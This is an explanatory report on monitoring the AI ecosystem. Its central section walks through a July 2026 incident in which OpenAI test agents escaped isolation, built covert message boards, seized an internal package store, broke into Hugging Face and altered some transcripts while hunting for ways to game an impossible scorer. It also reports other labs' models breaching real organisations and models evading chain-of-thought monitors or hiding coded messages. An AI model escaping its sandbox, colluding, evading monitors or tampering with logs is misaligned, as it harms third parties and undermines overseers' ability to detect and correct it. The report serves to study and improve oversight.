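# Monitoring the wider ecosystem of deployed AI models and their users

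## What monitoring a single AI system covers

Ecosystem monitoring of artificial intelligence means collecting and combining observations from many AI systems, organisations and users to find patterns that are not visible from any one of them alone. The AI ecosystem consists of the deployed models, the products and agents built on them, their suppliers, and the people and organisations that use them or are affected by them. Most monitoring today is single-system monitoring, in which someone, usually the company that runs the product, watches the inputs, outputs, reasoning and actions of one model or product. Ecosystem monitoring is meant to catch what that company would miss even if it monitored its own product well.

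Several parties can be involved in one AI product. The developer trains the model, a cloud host runs it on servers, and the deployer uses it in a product or process. One company may hold all these roles, as OpenAI largely does with ChatGPT, or different companies may hold them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Mistral Large, which Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts for other firms to build into their applications. Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and run the models without the developer's knowledge. Some products are agents, which are AI models connected to tools. An agent plans, acts and observes the result in a loop, on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal.

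### Six things to watch

NIST, the US standards agency, published an inventory of single-system monitoring in March 2026. The inventory, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts, and sorts the material into six categories. Functionality monitoring covers whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring covers whether the service runs reliably across its infrastructure. Human-factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of what people get from the system. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and rules. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects on people.

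Security monitoring of a single AI system uses classifiers, which are models with one narrow job such as spotting requests for malware, to score the user's text and then the model's answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude, the company's main model, prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations and used alongside human reviewers. A simpler check, hash matching, compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with a list of known child abuse material. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports based on hash matching and another 2,018 based on a classifier that looks for material not yet on any list. Anthropic runs these checks on the services it operates itself, which leaves open who runs them when customers reach a model through another company's cloud.

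Companies also look across an account's history, because a suspicious account can send messages that look harmless. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter refusal policy and monitoring that uses more context for accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Anthropic can switch off a tool for an account that shows signs of misuse. Its investigators also use software that summarises large volumes of conversations, which lets them find patterns of misuse that the standard classifiers did not catch.

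Agents need a further check because their actions may cause harm. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company runs misalignment monitoring on every external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically. A person using ChatGPT may then be asked to review the action, while a task sent through the API ends. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when agents in one of its security tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

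This reasoning is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. That advantage may not last. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers pushed it to. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's separate alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions, so the worry is more about monitoring becoming less effective than about the model behaving worse.

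Functionality monitoring is an older and more routine practice. A team records how the system performs at launch, decides how much deviation it will accept, and repeats the measurement. It looks for drift, which occurs when users' questions or the quality of the answers move away from the baseline. Answer quality is hard to measure because the team needs to know the right answers, and Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or nonexistent. A team may therefore know that its inputs have changed without knowing whether its outputs have got worse.

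The other categories of monitoring also have gaps. Operational monitoring depends on logs, which are scattered when a product runs on many servers. Pop-up surveys, a standard tool for monitoring human factors, get answers mostly from unhappy people. On compliance, one workshop participant complained that many organisations do not check whether customers who have fine-tuned a model are breaching the terms of service.

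Monitoring a single AI system works least well for large-scale impacts. Companies and regulators usually learn about harm through incidents, events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm (laws differ on the exact threshold), and sometimes through near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A count of either means little without a measure of exposure, which is how much the system was used, in conversations, users or agent-hours. Even a good count can miss a harm that affects thousands of people too slightly for any of them to notice. Rao and colleagues take this problem from earlier work on incident databases but do not try to solve it. They limit their document to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and they expressly exclude measures of the wider ecosystem, such as adoption.

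### Who can observe what

Developers often do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information back. Everyone else in the chain also lacks information, though the gaps differ. The table below describes the usual situation, which contracts can change. It draws on the breakdown by Stein and Dunlop (2024) in *Safe beyond sale*, a later breakdown by Stein and colleagues, and the visibility gaps that Rao and colleagues collected.

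| Party | Can usually observe | Usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, answers, reasoning and tool calls on services it runs itself; the accounts that use them | What a deployer's product does with the output; consequences in the world; copies of an open-weight model running elsewhere |
| Cloud host | Which customers run which models, how much and in which regions; outages | The purpose of the use; content, where customers expect privacy |
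| Deployer | Its own users' sessions; its own agents' logs and permissions; complaints | The model's training and internals; other organisations' agents; the same fault at other deployers |
| User | Their own requests and the results they get | Which checks ran; often which model answered; whether others had the same trouble |
| Affected outsider | The outcome, such as a rejected job application | Often, that an AI system played any part |
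| Regulator | Surveys, public data, whatever companies volunteer, and incident reports where the law requires them | Routine usage data; incidents that nobody reports |

In a hypothetical purchase, a customer asks a shopping agent on a Tuesday for a dishwasher under $600 that will arrive by Friday. The shopping company built its agent on one developer's model, and the shop's selling agent runs on another developer's model. The selling agent offers a machine for $560 with "delivery in three days". In the shop's system, that phrase means three working days after dispatch, but the shopping agent takes it to mean Friday and pays. The machine arrives the following Wednesday.

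Nobody's monitoring raises an alarm. Each developer has a record of a polite and lawful exchange that doesn't show when the dishwasher arrived. The cloud hosts have records of some of the traffic. The shopping company's log and the shop's log each show an agent that followed its instructions. The customer knows the dishwasher was late but probably not that two different models arranged the sale, and the plumber who kept Friday morning free knows even less. A regulator hears about it only if someone complains. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this type of failure as silent, because each agent acts on its own interpretation of the same words. Attribution, or establishing which agent took an action and which principal answers for it, would require somebody to compare the two companies' logs.

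One late dishwasher hardly justifies the trouble. But suppose the shop bought its agent from a supplier that serves 300 shops. The agent is then a shared dependency, meaning a model, dataset, software package or tool that many deployed systems rely on. If each shop normally has two delivery disputes a month and the ambiguous phrase adds one, a shop can't learn anything from the increase, since counts that small vary by one or two anyway. Across all 300 shops, though, disputes rise from 600 to 900. If disputes arise independently, chance moves a total of 600 by about 25 in a typical month (the square root of 600), so it can't plausibly explain a rise of 300. The pooled total is a population-level signal, a statistic computed over many systems or users that can be abnormal while each one looks normal. The supplier could compute it if the shops reported their disputes, but no shop could do so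 alone.

### Three tiers of governance

How much a deployer can see depends a good deal on who governs the other agents. In a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the environment in which they run. Oversight can still fail, since agents may act faster than people can review them, and two agents that each work as designed can cause a fault when they interact. But the organisation can collect all the records and shut down any part of the system.

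Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed or rules set by a platform, such as an online marketplace. A deployer can no longer inspect the design, configuration or current state of another organisation's agent, and each organisation's logs and identity records stay within that organisation unless the shared framework joins them. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller would see nothing wrong, and the buyer cannot undo the purchase alone, so the practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

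Federated arrangements also produce what the study calls a population-scale monitoring gap. A deployer with a complete view of its own agents still cannot see patterns across organisations that those agents may be part of. In these arrangements, a platform operator can close the gap, at least in principle, because it sits between the participants and can pool their data or require them to share incident reports.

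Open environments have no such operator. Agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure, and no authority can require them to identify themselves, keep logs or stop. By default, there is no point from which to monitor the whole population of agents, and no organisation to maintain one. Even counting the participants is hard. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. A deployer can also enter these conditions by accident if its agent follows a counterparty's link to outside infrastructure that no agreement covers.

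The scheme is based on published research and consultations with industry. Some of the failures it describes at the open tier have not yet appeared at scale. According to the same consultations, companies in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Most used agents for internal work that staff could check, or for tightly limited customer service. However, consumers' own agents were already starting to appear as "users" of those customer services, which involves companies in cross-boundary interactions whether or not they planned them.

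### Where the idea of ecosystem monitoring came from

Researchers were asking for monitoring that combines different types of information before agents were common. Stein and colleagues called this interconnected post-deployment monitoring. It would connect information about which products use a model, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. It would also link that information to specific measures for reducing risk, so that somebody acts on it. In their recruitment example, usage data might reveal that companies across the economy screen CVs with the same few AI systems, in which case a bias in one system would turn applicants away from many employers at once. An audit by a single employer could find the bias but couldn't show how widely it affected applicants elsewhere.

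They wanted governments to take the lead and listed data that governments could request, arguing that companies have little incentive to publish it and civil society cannot get it. They also acknowledged drawbacks, since users expect privacy, adoption figures are commercially sensitive, and attackers can learn from incident details.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting in Singapore, brought the term "AI ecosystem monitoring" to a wider audience. It distinguishes system monitoring, which helps developers oversee their own systems, from ecosystem monitoring, which helps society oversee the field. Its examples of ecosystem monitoring include tracking usage patterns and hardware, authenticating agents, logging, and checking companies' risk-management frameworks.

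A second edition followed in July 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It moved ecosystem monitoring out of the chapter on control and into a new one on societal resilience, and it put six things under the name:

- awareness of internal deployments, meaning the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies, for instance to automate research or safety oversight;
- cloud and hardware monitoring, to learn who uses computing power, where and for what;
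- user monitoring, to identify malicious users and also vulnerable ones;
- tracing how models spread, how people use them and what unexpected effects they have;
- data provenance, such as watermarks and detectors for AI-generated content;
- model provenance, which identifies a model and its origin, and matters most for open-weight models.

Agent identity moved to a neighbouring section on infrastructure for agents, and incident reporting moved to one on incident response. Internal deployment is the notable addition because no outsider in the table above regularly observes it. According to the 2026 paper, even basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research still need to be developed.

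Thorough awareness of AI use and of agents online is inherently hard to maintain. Adversaries can get around most monitoring methods, for example by spreading activity over several accounts or tampering with a watermark to remove it. There are also large gaps between the methods that exist and those in use. Overzealous user monitoring can obstruct researchers who probe models for flaws in good faith.

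The list is also looser than the 2024 idea. User monitoring, for example, is largely something a single company does with its own product, as when Anthropic detected customers who used Claude to automate cyberattacks. Most of the entries are separate instruments, and the list gives little space to the linking that Stein and colleagues treat as central. Linking appears mainly under usage tracing, where "infrastructure for sharing insights" is one of the key challenges listed.

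## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and who could see what

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face noticed within days and stopped them, but it didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know that they had attacked anyone. The two companies took until 20 July to work out that they were investigating the same event. Both later published detailed accounts, which makes this an unusually well-documented case of one company's systems harming another's.

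The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI ran both without the usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no direct access to the internet, but the agents got past those restrictions.

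### Who knew what, and when

The table relies mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). "Unaware" means that no published account shows awareness at the time.

| Date and event | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Other affected firms | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May: an agent leaves the first message for other agents | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware |
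| 26 May: agents reach the internet | One team sees some of the messages and the forbidden access | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware |
| 27 June: a security alert | Responders find the agents' message board and let the test run on | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware |
| 5–6 July: an outage | Responders find that agents had taken over an internal software store | Unaware | JFrog, which makes the store's software, learns of a flaw in it | Unaware |
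| 11–13 July: the intrusion | Unaware of it | Detects and contains it by the middle of the following week | Unaware | Unaware |
| 16–17 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | Learns of the intrusion and asks, as a customer, about its own data | Knows that AI agents did it, but not whose | Unaware | Learns that unidentified AI agents broke in |
| 19–20 July: a new alert at OpenAI | Connects its agents to the intrusion | Learns the likely source from OpenAI | Unaware | No change |
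| 21 July: OpenAI's statement | Investigating | Investigating with OpenAI | Can learn of it from the news | Learns that the models were OpenAI's |
| 28 July: OpenAI's update | Has found four accounts that agents used on four other services | No change | OpenAI is notifying the services; one, Modal, comments publicly | Learns of the four accounts |
| 26 August: final reports | Publishes its findings | No change | No change | Learns that the warning signs went back to May |

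The agents sent their first messages through a shared store of software packages, which OpenAI provided so that agents could install them without going online. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this three times before the intrusion. Around 26 May, one team noticed an agent using the message board. On 27 June, an alert about unusual network activity led responders to the board and to the ExploitGym run behind it, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic took the store offline. After discovering that agents had gained administrator control, responders rebuilt the store and closed the route the agents had used. According to OpenAI,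 the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had reached the internet again and built a new board.

Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained attack commands, because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers.

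By 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the attack in some detail, had fixed the vulnerabilities, and had told law enforcement (the FBI, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*). But it could only guess at the source. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, and did not raise the possibility that the attack came from a developer's own test.

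The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI was the source. On 19 July an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's research systems started a separate investigation. The following day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another service, and they warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up, and its evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Either company could have kept investigating its own part of the incident for some time, but they made the connection by comparing details, nine days after the intrusion began.

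The public took longer to learn what had happened. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named its models and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July. The earlier break-in at OpenAI became widely known only in August, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The report of 26 August disclosed the missed warnings from May and June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them.

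Other firms had even less evidence. The agents used one outside account as a relay and another to store data, and they read from two more. Software developer Simon Willison's dated log of such cases, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), quotes the response of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief said that a customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had used it, but that Modal's own platform was not compromised. So from Modal's side, a customer's application was doing roughly what it was built to do.

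### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

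*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them, which were meant to be isolated from one another, used the board and posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the attack, and over 90% of those joined in quickly.

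Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's first statement described them as looking for the test's solutions. Hugging Face could not have settled the question from its own logs, because it had only the agents' commands and OpenAI had their reasoning.

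The most useful finding for monitoring is that the agents together achieved things that the researchers thought even a very long-lived agent could not have managed alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. A reviewer who opened one transcript might see an agent asking for a file, which is odd but hardly alarming. The scale of the collaboration became visible only when someone read across hundreds of runs. OpenAI's review of past training found something similar. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Even inside one company, some of the warning came from patterns across many runs.

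Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Where the researchers looked at the agents' motives, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human reviewers. That is somewhat reassuring, but an investigator would still want a second set of logs to check the first against.

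The investigation had substantial limits:

- **Scope.** OpenAI limited it to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The events of May, the further break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, and OpenAI's own response were outside it.
- **Data.** A small part of the relevant activity was missing from the datasets. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Fortune (2026) put the share of agent logs that OpenAI had failed to preserve at about 10%.
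- **Access to the model.** OpenAI did not let the investigators use the internal model that drove most of the attack, according to the same article.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, against more than 100 in the private version. The researchers state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

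METR took no payment, although the researchers used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they admit this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

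I trust the rough counts more than the finer classifications of what the messages were about, because the classifications depend heavily on the AI analysis. The investigation contains no independent evidence about why OpenAI missed its early warnings.

### What other developers found in their logs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. It started on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, in the earliest case in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. On 27 July Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations, and the two it reached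 had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion, from January, in transcripts that the first search had overlooked. The transcripts had been in Anthropic's records for at least six months when staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe.

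Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered another company's systems, and *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that it made changes there. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, questioning whether the company's real-time detection was adequate. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Willison records that Google knew by July but confirmed it only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. In explanation, Google said that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it realised the company was real.

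The Google and Meta cases and Anthropic's four all involved the same outside testing company, Irregular. OpenAI also disclosed a case involving Irregular, in which a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. Anthropic describes the same kind of coincidence in one of its three original incidents. The four competing developers all relied on Irregular, but each held only its own transcripts.

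Outsiders found many of the other traces that OpenAI's agents had left. By mid-September, independent researchers had reported that the agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis and had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records and found test edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic. Willison dates the first of these edits to around 12 May, almost five months before the foundation announced them.

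The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, were much milder. Claude had submitted forms it should have left alone and worked around limits on access to data, sometimes on US government websites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

One of those forms went to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia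 police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026). The police had no practical way to discover that a model in a test had written the tip, because a false tip looks much like any other.

### Two separate failures

The Hugging Face case can be read as a straightforward failure of OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI's own account supports this reading. OpenAI says that safeguards it already used in its products would have flagged the behaviour, and that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. If the team had received that alert and stopped the tests, there would have been no intrusion for Hugging Face to detect.

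OpenAI found that one safeguard, which blocks dangerous hacking requests, would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym. But ExploitGym is a hacking test, so the safeguard would presumably have flagged the authorised work as well as the attack. A more relevant safeguard is a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, it would have caught most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried. OpenAI ran these checks itself, after it knew what to look for, and the outside investigators did not examine them.

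More alarms might not have helped much. On 27 June an alert worked and responders found the message board, but the test continued. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That change seems to me more important than adding another detector.

The other failure was in communication between the companies. Better monitoring inside OpenAI would not have fixed it, because monitoring alerts the company that runs it and not the victim, whatever the reporting laws may require. Even if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion at its first step on 11 July and shut everything down within minutes, Hugging Face would still have had a compromised system and an unknown attacker until somebody at OpenAI decided to call.

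Hugging Face also could not have known that OpenAI was the company to ask. The same signs might have come from another developer's test, a criminal using a commercial model, or an open-weight model. Perfect monitoring at OpenAI would have ruled out one of these explanations, and only if Hugging Face had a way to get an answer from OpenAI.

This second failure probably did Hugging Face little harm in July, since the company contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The delay may have harmed OpenAI more, because its agents kept running until 19 July, when they broke further into OpenAI's own systems. If the companies had compared evidence when they first spoke on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the agents two days earlier. Victims that had noticed nothing, such as the two organisations that Anthropic reached, got their only warning from the developer.

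The Irregular cases involve both failures. In January nobody could have warned the other developers about the faulty set-up, because Anthropic had not noticed its own intrusion. By July Google had noticed but saw no need to tell the public.

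## Choosing what to measure when AI systems interact

What to measure in an AI ecosystem depends on how agents can go wrong together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals end up with a bad outcome, even though another available outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as in a market.

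Counting failures for each pair of systems helps to find miscoordination. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two AI drivers had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. When both were ordinary versions of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one on US rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. That pair failed in 31 of 40. Either driver might have a perfect record among others trained on the same rules, so its own failure rate would not reveal the problem. For the late dishwasher described earlier, the useful count would be disputes for each combination of shopping agent and selling agent. There may be little data for each pair, since 50 agent products form 1,225 pairs. Old results also go out of date, because learning agents can switch from one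 convention to another, as they did in experiments that Hammond and colleagues cite.

Conflict between agents often involves a shared resource. A benchmark called GovSim put language-model agents in charge of a fishery, a common pasture or polluting factories. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced (as of 2024) kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. When one agent took too much, others often took more too. The useful measure here is the total that all agents take, compared with the rate at which the resource renews itself. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. Each of the other restaurants sees only one booking and one cancellation, but a booking platform could compare total bookings with meals eaten.

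Collusion can affect who sells what as well as prices. In the simulations of *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose quantities for firms that sold several products, and the agents divided up the market. A monitor that looked only at prices would miss part of this collusion. Agents might also collude through hidden messages. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got coded messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

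Behind these failures, Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others don't;
- network effects, where a small change in the connections between agents changes the whole group's behaviour;
- selection pressures, which favour agents with undesirable traits;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops;
- problems of commitment and trust;
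- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that no member has;
- weaknesses in multi-agent security.

Most of the mechanisms by which interacting AI systems fail can lead to more than one kind of failure, so it is more practical to build measurements around mechanisms than around kinds of failure. Three mechanisms can be measured with simple statistics: agents acting at the same time, behaviour spreading from agent to agent, and prices staying high without an agreement.

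### Agents that act at the same time

Hammond and colleagues warn of "hyper-switching", in which AI assistants move their users between products so readily that they could cause a bank run. The danger depends on how much the agents act together, and even a very small amount is enough to matter.

Suppose that n agents each move money in or out of a bank every day. Each agent's daily movement has variance σ², and any two agents' movements have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of the n individual variances plus a term ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents:

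Var(sum) = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.01, the bracket equals 1 + 999 × 0.01, or 10.99, so the total has about 11 times the variance it would have if the agents acted independently. If each agent's daily movement has a standard deviation of $100, the total has a standard deviation of about $3,200 when the agents are independent and about $10,500 with the correlation. A bank that prepares for swings of two standard deviations would need to cover about $21,000 instead of $6,300.

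No single agent looks any different, because its movements still have a standard deviation of $100 and a common influence would explain only about 1% of their variance. Comparing two agents hardly helps either, since it would take roughly 40,000 days of data, or more than a century, to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. But an 11-fold increase in the variance of the total would stand out within a month. If the total has R times the variance expected from n independent agents, a monitor can also calculate the average correlation as (R − 1)/(n − 1).

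This calculation treats the correlation as constant, which may be wrong for a bank run. Suppose instead that the agents act independently on 99% of days, but on the other 1%, which come at random, they all move the same amount in the same direction. The average correlation is still 0.01 and the long-run variance is the same. But a typical swing on the bad days is $100,000, and a month of data has about a 74% chance of containing no bad days. Variance on ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to the worst day. A monitor would also want data from past shocks, or tests that give many agents the same bad news.

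AI agents that manage bank customers' money may all make withdrawals at the same time because it is payday or because they run on the same model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the second case monoculture collapse, meaning that similar models fail on the same inputs. A bank could check for a payday effect by looking at customers who manage their own money. If those customers' withdrawals rise on the same days and by as much, the agents are probably not the cause.

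### Behaviour that spreads between agents

One agent's output is often another agent's input, so an error or a malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent. Epidemiologists describe spread with a reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case causes. For agents, it is the number of contacts a newly affected agent has with unaffected ones, multiplied by the chance of passing on the error or instruction at each contact.

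If an agent has 8 contacts and a 10% chance of passing a behaviour to each, the reproduction number is 0.8, and the behaviour dies out. An outbreak that starts with 100 agents reaches another 80, then 64, then 51, and stops at about 500 in all. If the chance is 20%, the reproduction number is 1.6. The same 100 agents then lead to 160 new cases, then 256, and about 11,000 in the tenth round alone, as long as enough unaffected agents are left. Halving the contacts to 4 would lower the reproduction number to 0.8, so a platform could stop the spread without making any agent more resistant.

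The average number of contacts can mislead when a few agents have most of them. Imagine that 990 agents have 4 contacts each and ten hubs have 404 each. The average is 8, which suggests a reproduction number of 0.8 if each contact has a 10% chance of passing on the behaviour. But about half of all contacts lead to a hub, and a hub passes the behaviour to about 40 others, so a newly affected agent causes about 20 new cases on average. A monitor should average over newly affected agents, because averaging over all agents understates the danger. A shared message board, like the one in the Hugging Face case, can also act as a hub, since one note there reaches every agent that reads it.

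The chance that an agent passes on a claim may also change as the claim spreads. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report describes conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. If an agent accepts a false claim 10% of the time from one source but 20% of the time when several sources repeat it, the claim could die out if only a few agents repeat it at first but spread if more do. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the order in which agents respond to one another can also change the judgement that the same group reaches.

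In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose two measures of spread, which they have not yet tested: the time an error takes to reach half the agents, and the share of agents that have adopted a risky behaviour. The first is useful for comparing designs in a laboratory, but in a live system it is available only after half the agents have the error, which is too late for a warning. The reproduction number, which is the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the error, can give an earlier warning because it can exceed 1 while only a handful of agents are affected. A monitor could estimate it by dividing the number of new cases in one round by the number in the previous round, provided it can recognise a case. To detect malicious instructions, Bisconti and colleagues suggest looking for the same unusual wording in the outputs of agents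 that nobody prompted to use it.

The number of agents showing a behaviour can rise because the behaviour is spreading between them or because they share a common cause. A faulty software update, for example, can change thousands of agents within an hour, even if they never exchange a message. Records of contacts would help to separate the two explanations. If the behaviour is spreading, agents in contact with earlier cases should change sooner than similar agents without such contact, whereas contact should make no difference if an update caused the change.

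### Why prices can stay high without an agreement

Collusion can be explicit, with firms meeting or exchanging messages, or tacit, with each firm watching the others' prices and responding to them. Tacit collusion needs no messages because the prices carry enough information.

In an invented example, two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €100 a day. One station cuts its price by a cent, wins all the customers and earns €180 a day (2,000 litres at 9 cents). If the rival takes a week to match the cut, the first station gains €560. After that, both earn €90 a day, and it takes eight weeks of lower profits to cancel the gain, so the cut may well be worth making.

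Suppose that both stations use software that matches a price cut within an hour. The first station gains only about €3.30 from a cut and loses that much to the lower margin in eight hours. Neither station has a reason to cut, so the margin stays at 10 cents. Anyone who saw only the response to a price cut would think the stations were competing fiercely.

### The German petrol stations

The strongest field evidence concerns an earlier generation of pricing software, not language models. It comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report price changes to a public authority in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to study what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

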